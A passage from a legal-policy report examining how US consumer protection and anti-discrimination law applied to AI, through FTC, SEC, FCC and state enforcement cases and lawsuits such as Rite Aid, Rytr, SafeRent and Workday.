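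Raji and colleagues acknowledged that some of these remedies deliver little. They noted that the FTC had made no new rules under its main power over unfair and deceptive practices since 1980. Warranty damages are roughly limited to the value of the sale, and defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. Consumer law is also aimed at businesses and would not easily reach a state agency, so in their Michigan example Russell would have had to argue that the state had denied him due process.

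The argument also applies only to AI that fails. A model that accurately helps someone make a pathogen is not defective in this sense, and models have become far more capable since 2022. Treating AI as a faulty product is therefore a much better response to complaints about bad screening tools than to Tegmark.

### Why the law produced so few cases

In *The Next Frontier in AI Regulation Is Procedure*, Arnold and Musser (2023) started from the premise that existing law covered AI and tried to explain why it was rarely enforced. Zachary Arnold was a lawyer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Micah Musser was a law student who had worked there. They used hiring to show that existing law can apply to software without mentioning it. Under its four-fifths rule, the EEOC presumes discrimination if one group's success rate is less than 80 per cent of another's.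 The hiring program described earlier passed women at half the rate of men, so it fails the test, as a prejudiced manager with the same results would.

Yet in August 2023 they wrote that the FTC had never accused a specific AI company of breaking the law. That was fair for chatbot makers, but it left out the firms that had to destroy algorithms, and Mintz dates the FTC's first case over misleading claims about AI to the same month. Their explanations included that agencies were still learning, and that an agency must give companies fair notice before applying a broad old statute to something new. The FTC began treating careless data security as a breach of Section 5 in 2002, but no court explicitly upheld that reading until 2015, when one did so partly because of the agency's informal statements and earlier cases. This makes the blog posts in Thierer's inventory look more useful, as groundwork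 for later lawsuits. But the FTC brought dozens of data security cases before that ruling, so the need for notice cannot explain all of the inactivity on AI.

Arnold and Musser put more weight on procedure, meaning the rules about who may sue, who must prove what, which evidence counts and who hears the dispute. If only an agency may sue, its budget limits enforcement. Congress addressed this problem in the 1970s by letting private citizens sue polluters, and in 1991 by letting people sue over automated calls and junk faxes they received. The 1991 act lets the recipient of an unlawful call claim $500 even if it did no measurable damage, which makes a trivial injury worth a lawsuit. Section 5 gives individuals no right to sue, so a person deceived by a chatbot company must use state law or hope that the FTC acts.

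Where people bring claims matters too. Nineteenth-century employers could in theory be liable for workers' injuries, but few workers could afford to sue. States replaced the lawsuits with an administrative system that paid injured workers without proof of fault. Arnold and Musser wondered whether something similar would help people who lose welfare benefits because of a faulty model.

Arnold and Musser used stagecoach accidents to illustrate the problem of evidence. Until the mid-nineteenth century, courts barred anyone with an interest in the outcome from testifying, so a passenger hurt in a crash could sue the driver but could not describe the accident in court. A rejected job applicant faces a similar problem today, because she must produce evidence of unequal effects before the employer has to justify its software, and the employer holds that evidence. Arnold and Musser asked how much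 a claimant should have to show before the burden shifts to the company, and what powers claimants need to obtain private evidence such as training data.

Arnold and Musser gave no figures for the number of good claims that procedure had kept out of court, so their explanation rests on historical analogies, which are imperfect. Americans still receive billions of robocalls a year, and workers gave up the right to sue their employers for most injuries in exchange for quicker payment. Both reforms also needed new statutes, as would most of the changes Arnold and Musser had in mind for AI. They agreed with Thierer that the law already covered AI, but thought legislators would have to act before ordinary people could use that law.

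## Consumer protection law: who was charged and for what

On 8 August 2023 the FTC sued Automators AI, a firm that took money from people who wanted to own online shops and told them that AI would make the shops profitable. That same month, Arnold and Musser wrote that the FTC had never accused a specific AI company of breaking the law. Over the next sixteen months the FTC brought eight more cases involving AI. Together, the cases show fairly well what consumer protection law could do about AI and how the FTC chose to use it.

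### How the FTC proves a breach of Section 5

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company misled reasonable consumers, or was likely to, about something material, meaning likely to affect what they did. The FTC also treats a factual claim about a product as implying that the seller has evidence for it. An untested claim can therefore be deceptive even if it later proves true. This matters for AI because sellers often do not know how accurate their systems are.

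A practice can be unfair without any false statement. For a practice to be unfair, the FTC Act has since 1994 required substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC had already excluded speculative harm and said that emotional distress would not ordinarily be enough.

Winning a Section 5 case does not by itself bring in much money. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC's main power to seek injunctions does not let it recover customers' losses. The FTC can still ask a court directly for refunds if a company broke a specific rule, such as the Business Opportunity Rule, which requires sellers of ready-made businesses to have written evidence for the earnings they promise. It usually cannot fine a company until the company violates an order. In late 2024 the FTC put the maximum fine at $51,744 per violation.

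### Nine cases

All nine actions in the table appear in the FTC's January 2025 summary of its AI work (FTC, 2025). The table leaves out cases about companies using data they had no right to use, because those belong to privacy law. It also leaves out three cases in which AI was a side issue. The FTC alleged that CRI Genetics misled customers about the accuracy of its DNA reports, that NGL Labs overstated the AI moderation in its anonymous messaging app, and that Career Step used AI to recruit students for bogus training.

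| Date | Defendant | What the FTC alleged | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2023 | Automators AI | Promised profits from online shops run with AI; customers lost over $22 million | Deception; Business Opportunity Rule; Consumer Review Fairness Act | Judgment of $21.8 million, partly suspended; lifetime bans for most defendants |
| 19 December 2023 | Rite Aid | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Unfairness; breach of a 2010 FTC order | Five-year ban on face recognition for surveillance |
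| June 2024 | FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from shops with "AI-powered" software; customers lost over $15.9 million | Deception; Business Opportunity Rule | Permanent ban for the owner; surrender of assets |
| 25 September 2024 | Ascend Ecom | Promised passive income from AI-run shops; customers lost at least $25 million | Deception; Business Opportunity Rule | Permanent bans for the operators |
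| 25 September 2024 | Ecommerce Empire Builders | Sold courses and shops, at up to $35,000, with unsupported promises of income | Deception; Business Opportunity Rule | Permanent ban for the operator |
| 25 September 2024 | DoNotPay | Sold a "robot lawyer" without testing it against human lawyers | Deception | $193,000 and a notice to past subscribers |
| 25 September 2024 | Rytr | Offered a tool that wrote customer reviews | Supplying the means of deception; unfairness | Ban on review tools, which the FTC set aside in December 2025 |
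| 26 November 2024 | Evolv | Claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons | Deception | Some schools could cancel contracts; no unsupported claims |
| 3 December 2024 | IntelliVision | Claimed that its face recognition had no racial or gender bias | Deception | No such claims without reliable testing |

The FTC (2024) announced its Operation AI Comply sweep on 25 September 2024. The sweep included the FBA Machine case, which the FTC had filed in June. None of the nine cases went to trial, so the table mostly lists what the FTC alleged and what companies agreed to. An update to *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (Werner, 2024) dates the bans on the operators of Ascend and Ecommerce Empire Builders to mid-2025.

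### False claims about AI

Four of the defendants sold ready-made online shops that would supposedly earn their owners an income. Customers of one, Automators, paid between $10,000 and $125,000, and most never recovered the money. According to the FTC, Amazon and Walmart routinely suspended the shops for breaking their policies. Mintz's *FTC Files Complaint on AI-Related Misleading Claims* (2023) reports that one Automators advertisement offered to use tools like ChatGPT to build up an Amazon shop. But according to National Law Review's *The FTC and the Mere Mention of AI* (2023), the case "hardly involves AI at all", because the FTC did not even allege that the firm had used any.

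These cases involved by far the most money. Automators, FBA Machine and Ascend, the three schemes with published totals, cost their customers nearly $63 million between them and would have broken the law even if they had never mentioned AI. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) similarly describes four of the five cases in the September sweep as routine apart from the connection to AI.

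DoNotPay was one of those four, but in its case the FTC did have to consider what the software could do. The company told people that they could sue for assault without a lawyer and that it would replace the $200 billion legal industry. According to the complaint, it had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, and it had not hired any lawyers. It also offered to check a small firm's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. All five commissioners voted for the case. The final order, which the FTC (2025) approved in January 2025, allows DoNotPay to keep selling legal help but bars it from advertising that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has the evidence.

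Evolv's scanners were in more than 800 American schools when the FTC sued. The company had said that they would find weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70 per cent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. Officials raised the sensitivity, which produced a false alarm rate of 50 per cent. The FTC charged Evolv over its advertising, not over the missed knife. The settlement let certain schools cancel their contracts but did not compensate the student, who would have needed a private lawsuit.

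IntelliVision, which made face recognition software for home security, said it had trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and altered them to make more. The company also lacked adequate evidence for its claim that the software had zero bias. Under the order, it may not describe its software as accurate or unbiased without competent testing. Regulators have seldom come closer to requiring an AI developer to test its product, but the order applies to only one company, which can still sell untested software if it makes no claims about accuracy or bias.

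### Rite Aid's cameras

The way the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition was enough to get it into trouble, even without a false statement. From 2012 to 2020 it used the technology in some of its shops to spot people it suspected of earlier theft or other misconduct. Cameras photographed customers, and software compared their faces with a database of tens of thousands of "persons of interest". When the software found a close enough match, employees got an alert on their phones with an instruction, most often to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The alert generally left out the software's confidence score, so an employee could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

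In its complaint, the FTC (2023) described many failures by Rite Aid. The company did not ask its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software, even though the contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. It told security staff to enrol as many people as possible, and they often used blurry footage. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system sent over 5,000 alerts in shops more than 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the suspect. One picture uploaded in the Bronx set off more than 1,000 alerts in about two months, over 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff were supposed to record the result of every alert but skipped about two-thirds of them, so the company could not calculate its error rate.

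To show unfairness, the FTC first had to show substantial injury. It described employees following shoppers, searching them, accusing them of theft in front of their families and keeping them from buying medicine. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. They called the police on a Black woman whom the software had matched with a picture of, in employees' words, "a white lady with blonde hair". Shoppers could hardly have avoided any of this, because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and told its staff not to reveal it. The FTC ended its account of the injury with a one-sentence denial that the benefits outweighed the harm.

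A court might have questioned whether the injury was enough, since much of it was humiliation, which ordinarily does not qualify under the 1980 policy statement, though a search or a refusal to sell medicine goes beyond hurt feelings. Rite Aid could also have argued that catching thieves keeps prices down and shops open. The FTC would probably have had a good answer, because it objected to Rite Aid's failure to test the software, train its staff or remove pictures that kept producing errors, not to face recognition itself. Rite Aid could have taken those precautions and still caught thieves.

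The case was also about race. Roughly 80 per cent of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the shops with face recognition were in areas where another group was the largest. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* calls this the first Section 5 action over alleged algorithmic bias. The federal ban on racial discrimination in public places covers hotels and restaurants but generally not shops, so an unfairness charge may have been the most practical option for federal officials.

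Rite Aid replied that it had run a pilot in a limited number of stores and had ended it more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. The complaint implies a few hundred shops at most in a chain of more than 2,000, so "limited" is defensible. The FTC's main remedy, a five-year ban that Rite Aid agreed to, changed little because the company had already stopped using the technology. Rite Aid also had to delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them, and to warn customers if it used such a system in future, but it paid nothing. It was in bankruptcy when the FTC filed the case, and it closed its last shops in 2025. The two vendors whose software had made the mistakes were not defendants.

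### Rytr and the review tool

Rytr sold a writing assistant with more than 40 templates for text such as emails, job descriptions and song lyrics. One template wrote customer reviews. A user typed in a product title or some keywords, and the software returned a detailed review containing particulars the user had never supplied. Subscribers who paid $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews. According to *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), the complaint cited 24 subscribers who had each produced over 10,000 reviews and 114 who had each produced over 1,000.

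The FTC charged Rytr with unfairness, because the tool was likely to fill the market with fake reviews. The agency also relied on a theory called means and instrumentalities, which makes a company liable under Section 5 if it gives others the means to deceive the public. The theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court decision about a company that sold falsely labelled woollen clothes to shops. The shopkeepers knew the labels were false, but their customers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible.

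The commissioners split 3–2. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, pointed out that some of the older cases involved products that were deceptive in themselves, such as mislabelled art, or that had no honest use, such as boards for illegal lotteries. Others involved sellers who wrote false marketing material for someone else to repeat. Rytr's tool had an honest use, because it could help a satisfied customer who found writing difficult. Ferguson argued that if possible misuse were enough, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would also be breaking the law. He would have required the FTC to prove that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that its customers were using the tool to deceive. Earlier that year the FTC had added a similar requirement to a proposed rule on impersonation, after businesses objected that they would otherwise be liable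 for customers they did not control. Copyright law treats sellers of video recorders similarly.

Holyoak concentrated on unfairness. The FTC had not alleged that anyone ever posted one of these reviews, so in her view the injury was speculative. She also thought the FTC had ignored the benefits. A dog owner reviewing a shampoo might see a sentence about shedding in the generated draft, remember that the dog had been shedding more, and write a more useful review. More broadly, she complained that the FTC used settlements to try out theories that courts would reject, and that other companies changed their behaviour out of fear of those theories.

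The lack of even one published review is a serious gap in the FTC's case, and the agency might have filled it by searching for the drafts online. The comparison with pencils is less persuasive, because a pencil maker cannot see what people write, while Rytr's records showed who had generated 10,000 reviews, more than anyone needs to describe their own shopping. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume examples seemed likely to be fake if anyone used them. Ferguson's test depends on whether those records gave Rytr reason to know about fraud, and the majority never alleged that they did.

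The order became final on 16 December 2024. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set it aside by two votes to none, with Ferguson now chairman. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, he and Mark Meador held that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a breach of Section 5, so the order burdened AI innovation without correcting any breach. The Trump administration had told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to look for such orders, and this was the first one the FTC dropped under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Rytr agreed to the reversal. The commissioners did not rely on any new facts about the company, and no court considered the legal theory. Rytr had withdrawn the review template before the FTC announced the case, so the reversal probably matters more to other developers, who can now expect the FTC to look for evidence of knowledge before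 it charges them with supplying a tool.

The dispute did not extend to false advertising. Ferguson wrote that "Congress has not given us the power to regulate AI", but in the same statement he supported the DoNotPay case and said that people who lie with AI should face the same punishment as people who lie with quill and parchment. The FTC kept bringing such cases under him. In March 2026 it settled with Air AI and banned its owners from marketing business opportunities, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks to Ban Air AI From Marketing Business Opportunities*.

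### Who the defendants were

Seven of the nine cases in the table concerned false claims about AI. Only Rite Aid's concerned harm a company had done by using AI, and in Rytr's the FTC alleged harm that other people might do with its tool. Even the count of seven overstates the FTC's focus on AI, since the main lie in the four online shop cases was about earnings. The cases disprove the claim that no law covered AI, at least for advertising. They are weaker evidence about enforcement, because the FTC punished companies much more often for what they said about AI than for what their AI did.

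Rite Aid was also the only large company charged, and it was bankrupt. Evolv was publicly traded but had revenue of only about $80 million in 2023, and IntelliVision belonged to a group that makes home automation equipment. Most of the others were small businesses, some run by one, two or three people. The FTC was also investigating OpenAI from July 2023 but had announced no charge by the end of 2024. A former head of its consumer protection bureau said in *What the FTC Investigation Into OpenAI Means for the Future of AI* (Glover, 2023) that FTC investigations generally take a year or two.

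The cases themselves suggest a longer wait. In the seven where the start of the conduct is known, the FTC acted two and a half to eleven years later, and in most of them after a little more than three. Rytr, for example, had sold its writing assistant since April 2021. The FTC could move quickly once it went to court, and a judge halted Automators' business three days after the complaint. But if a company had started deceiving customers about a chatbot in the month after ChatGPT's release, a three-year gap would have put the FTC's case at the end of 2025. The small number of generative AI cases before 2025 is therefore poor evidence that the law did not cover the technology.

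Arnold and Musser's statement of August 2023 was wrong if "AI company" includes Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition for sale to other businesses. In January 2021, the FTC charged Everalbum with deceiving those customers. Automators is a worse counterexample because it sold shops, not AI. If Arnold and Musser meant companies that sold generative AI, their statement was true until the FTC charged DoNotPay and Rytr thirteen months later. It was still true of the developers of general-purpose models at the end of 2024.

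### Other enforcers

Other agencies had powers that the FTC lacked. The SEC, which polices the American investment industry, can fine a firm for a first offence under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. On 18 March 2024 it fined two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for breaking that act by making false claims about AI. Delphia had said that its investment algorithm learned from its clients' data, and Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.

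In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarised patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a rate of severe "hallucinations" (serious invented statements) of less than one in 100,000. Texas alleged under its ordinary consumer law that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied this and paid nothing, but agreed to explain how it calculated any such figure and to tell customers about harmful uses of its products. The case is a more useful precedent for generative AI than most of the FTC's because hospitals could not easily have checked the number, and a doctor who trusted it might have read the summaries less carefully.

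The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, dealt with a case in which AI was used to deceive voters. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. On 8 February the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the 1991 act on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use one. People who received calls with cloned voices could therefore claim $500 under the act, without a new statute. However, the Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the act.

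In September 2024, the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million under a ban on falsifying caller identification that predated its new ruling. The calls had appeared to come from a local Democrat's phone number. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

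Consumers could also bring claims without an agency. Jake Moffatt, a Canadian whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the discount within 90 days. This contradicted the airline's policy, which another page of the website explained correctly, and Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2024 a small claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, an argument the tribunal called remarkable. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot. The decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal's reasoning did not depend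 on how the chatbot worked. The case took fifteen months, and Moffatt was awarded about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

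## Discrimination law: hiring, lending and housing

Federal discrimination law covers hiring, lending and housing more directly than it covered Rite Aid's shops, through statutes that Congress passed between 1964 and 1974. People who suffer discrimination in these markets can sue. The claim that no law covered AI was therefore weakest here. The American cases with the closest scrutiny of how an algorithm treated people also arose in these markets.

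### Intent and effect

Intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. It does not require malice. An employer who rejects a 58-year-old woman because he expects her to retire soon breaks the Age Discrimination in Employment Act even if he likes her. Software has no intentions, so any intent lies with the people who write or adopt its rules.

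Disparate impact needs no bad intention at all. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971, in a case about a North Carolina power company that required a high school diploma and passing marks on two general tests for its better jobs. The requirements kept out far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that either predicted how well anyone did the work. Under Title VII, such a case has three steps:

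1. The applicant identifies a hiring practice and shows that it causes a significant difference between groups.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory method that the employer refused to adopt.

Age claims are harder to win, because an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

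### The four-fifths rule

Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a quick check for the first step. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women pass an initial screen. Dividing the women's pass rate of 40 per cent by the men's 60 per cent gives 0.67. This is below four-fifths (0.8), so the agencies would ordinarily regard the screen as having a disparate impact. The employer would have needed to pass 48 women to reach the threshold.

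The ratio is 0.67 whether a manager read the applications or a program scored them, because it depends only on how many people in each group applied and how many passed. The employer's reasons matter only at the second step, where in either case the employer has to justify the screen by its connection to the job.

The rule is only a rough guide because it does not account for the number of applicants. Courts also ask how likely it is that chance produced the difference, and they usually look for a gap of at least two standard deviations.

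| Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | Fails | 2.8 |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | Fails | 0.9 |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,700 of 10,000 | 0.95 | Passes | 4.3 |

The second employer fails the rule, but chance could easily explain its result. The third passes, but chance almost certainly does not explain why 300 fewer women got through. A program that screens applicants for thousands of employers is more likely to produce results like the third employer's, so a vendor that advertises compliance with the four-fifths rule has not ruled out disparate impact.

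Software can even make a class action easier to bring. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together, largely because thousands of local managers had made the pay and promotion decisions and the women could not identify a common policy. A program that applies the same scoring method to everyone looks much more like a common policy.

### A cut-off by date of birth

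The EEOC's best-known AI case concerned very simple software. In May 2022 it sued iTutorGroup, which hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its recruitment platform to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to HR Dive, one applicant was rejected immediately, reapplied about a day later with only the date of birth changed to a more recent one, and was offered an interview. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but agreed in August 2023 to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants, an average of less than $1,825 each.

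Claims Journal (2023) described the suit as the EEOC's first over a company's use of AI in employment decisions. "AI" is a loose description here, because comparing a date of birth with a cut-off takes one line of code. The case shows that an employer cannot escape the age law by having a program carry out its rejections. It is less useful as a guide to systems that learn from data, where designers never write down a rule about age and an applicant could not expose discrimination by changing one line of a form.

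### Meta's housing advertisements

On 21 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, the Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, alleging both kinds of discrimination. It announced a settlement the same day. The Fair Housing Act covers advertisements as well as sales and rentals. The department alleged that Meta let advertisers use protected traits to choose who could see housing advertisements, and that a tool called Special Ad Audience used such traits to find users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also alleged that Meta's delivery system used protected traits to select which people in the chosen audience saw the advertisement. This last allegation was the most far-reaching, because a landlord could aim an advertisement at a whole city and Meta's algorithm might still show it mainly to one group.

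Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum and about half a minute of its revenue that year. More importantly, it had to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and build a system to reduce the disparities in ad delivery, with a court overseeing its compliance until June 2026.

For each advertisement, the new system compares a group's share of the showings with its share of all advertisements recently shown to the eligible audience. If men received 40 per cent of the showings of a housing advertisement but half of all advertisements recently shown to the eligible audience, the "variance" would be 10 per cent, meaning that Meta would have to move a tenth of the showings from women to men to match the audience. The system corrects the gap by raising or lowering the advertiser's bids for particular users. According to the Justice Department, by the end of 2023 Meta had to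 keep variance at 10 per cent or less for 91.7 per cent of housing advertisements when measured by sex and 81 per cent when measured by estimated race. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, verified that Meta had met its targets from May to August 2024.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system by running pairs of identical advertisements, one with it and one without. The system reduced variance, but the advertisements reached fewer people and cost more per person reached. The researchers also criticised the settlement's targets, which count how many times an advertisement is shown, not how many people see it. Meta could meet them by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same users, or by showing it less often to the better-served group. Guidehouse, which Meta paid,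 used data that Meta supplied and ran no test advertisements. When the researchers instead split the budget between groups, they reached more people in every group for less money, so the extra cost seems to come from Meta's design.

These are serious criticisms of the remedy, but the department still used a 1968 statute to make one of the world's largest technology companies change an algorithm it was using. The FTC's cases over false claims about AI, by contrast, mostly changed what companies said.

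### SafeRent's tenant score

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a good reference from her landlord and a federal voucher that would pay most of her rent. SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants for landlords, gave her a score below the building's minimum, and the management company turned her down and said it did not accept appeals. In May 2022 she and another applicant sued. They argued that the score relied heavily on credit history and ignored the value of the voucher, and that it therefore disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, who were more likely to have vouchers and low credit scores.

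SafeRent replied that it was not a landlord and did not decide who got a flat. In January 2023 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting the applicants, which the four agencies later cited in their joint statement. In July the judge refused to dismiss the fair housing claims against SafeRent.

The parties settled, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including legal fees. It also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless independent experts had validated the score. This restriction is close to a requirement for approval before release, though it covers only one product and one group of tenants and resulted from a private lawsuit. The court never decided whether the score was discriminatory, so other vendors learned that a court might hear such a claim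 but not what would defeat it.

### Why Workday had to answer for its customers' rejections

Workday, which sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, made much the same argument as SafeRent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued it in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which suggested nobody had read his application.

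Title VII binds employers, and it defines an employer to include its agents. Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, but the court let the claims proceed because Mobley had adequately alleged that Workday acted as an agent of its customers, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. Judge Rita Lin reasoned in July 2024 that the customers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, deciding whom to reject and whom to advance. The maker of a spreadsheet would not be an agent, because an employer who sorts names in a spreadsheet still makes the choice. She wrote that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims continue.

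The ruling extended discrimination law beyond deployers to a developer, at least where the developer's product does the screening. It does not clearly cover the developer of a general-purpose model that an employer has instructed to rank CVs, since that developer might not know that anyone is using the model to hire.

In May 2025 Lin allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group. Workday had objected that its tools behaved differently for different employers, but she found that Mobley had alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The group might include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin wrote that "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday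 AI Hiring Suit*). The decision was preliminary, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) told clients that the standard at this stage is easy to meet.

Lin mostly ruled against Workday again in 2026. In March, HR Dive (2026) reported, she held that the age law lets job applicants as well as employees sue over disparate impact, although two federal appeals courts had ruled otherwise. In June she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software penalised gaps in employment that can indicate illness, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

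By November more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the group and refuse the wider class action the applicants wanted over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it argued there was no evidence its AI had scored the overwhelming majority of them. Workday said applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. It also said the applicants' expert had not analysed age because the data obtained from Workday did not include it.

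Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday is right about the 500 employers, its AI may have had little to do with many of the rejections, but the applicants' reply was not yet public in mid-November. Almost four years after Mobley sued, the court has decided who can be liable but not whether the software discriminates.

### What a rejected person knows

Rejected applicants cannot see the employer's figures, which makes disparate impact hard to prove, as Workday's latest arguments show. Surveys cited by Claims Journal found that more than 80 per cent of American employers use AI tools in hiring, yet there have been few lawsuits. Experts suggested to the journal that many applicants do not know an employer has used AI and that such cases are complex. The iTutorGroup applicant learned what had happened by trying a second date of birth, and Mobley had to infer it from the time on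 an email.

A person who is refused credit is in a better position, because the lender must give specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements this duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires these to be the factors the lender actually considered. The law offers two ways to identify them in an ordinary scoring system. The lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for successful applicants or with the average for all applicants. Suppose a lender using the first method gives an applicant 20 points for income, where successful applicants average 30, and 10 for length of credit history, where they average 35. Credit history is the main reason for the refusal, because the applicant fell 25 points short on it and only 10 short on income.

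A complex model may have no such points to compare. In its May 2022 circular, which the joint statement cited, the CFPB did not accept this as an excuse. Many lenders use a second program to estimate which factors influenced the model's output. The CFPB warned that these estimates are approximate and that a lender must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models.

The CFPB's September 2023 circular dealt with lenders that just ticked a reason on its sample form. If a lender refused someone because of their occupation, "insufficient income" would be the wrong reason to give, even if the model used occupation to predict future earnings. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

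Using an algorithm is also no defence to a charge of discrimination. The lender chose the algorithm and is legally responsible for its lending decisions, however it makes them. The duty to give reasons goes further, because a lender can break it without discriminating against anyone. The duty therefore limits in practice which models lenders can use, although the law does not mention models. But each applicant learns the reasons for only one decision, not how the lender treated other groups, so the reasons help people correct mistakes more than they help anyone prove disparate impact.

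### New York City's audit law

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, a law specifically on automated hiring and promotion tools that was meant to give job applicants some of the information they lacked. Employers that use these tools must have an independent auditor test them every year for differences by sex and race, publish the results, and tell candidates that they use the tools. The law sets no maximum difference. An employer can comply by publishing results that show its tool selects one group at half the rate of another, but those results would be good evidence in a Title VII case.

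The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same program and differ only in that one gives its score slightly more weight than an interview, only that one needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checks and emails to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fourteen of the reports and 12 of the notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York.

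The researchers explained why these figures cannot show that about 95 per cent of employers had broken the law. If the students found no audit report, the employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the rules, or might have posted the report where the students could not find it. Some employers may have emailed their notices after people applied, and the students would not have seen these because they did not apply. The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report breaks the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

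Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients risked a fine of up to $1,500 a day, but publishing a bad result could lead to a much more expensive discrimination suit. The published audits also left out a fifth of the ratios, as the rules allow for groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data.

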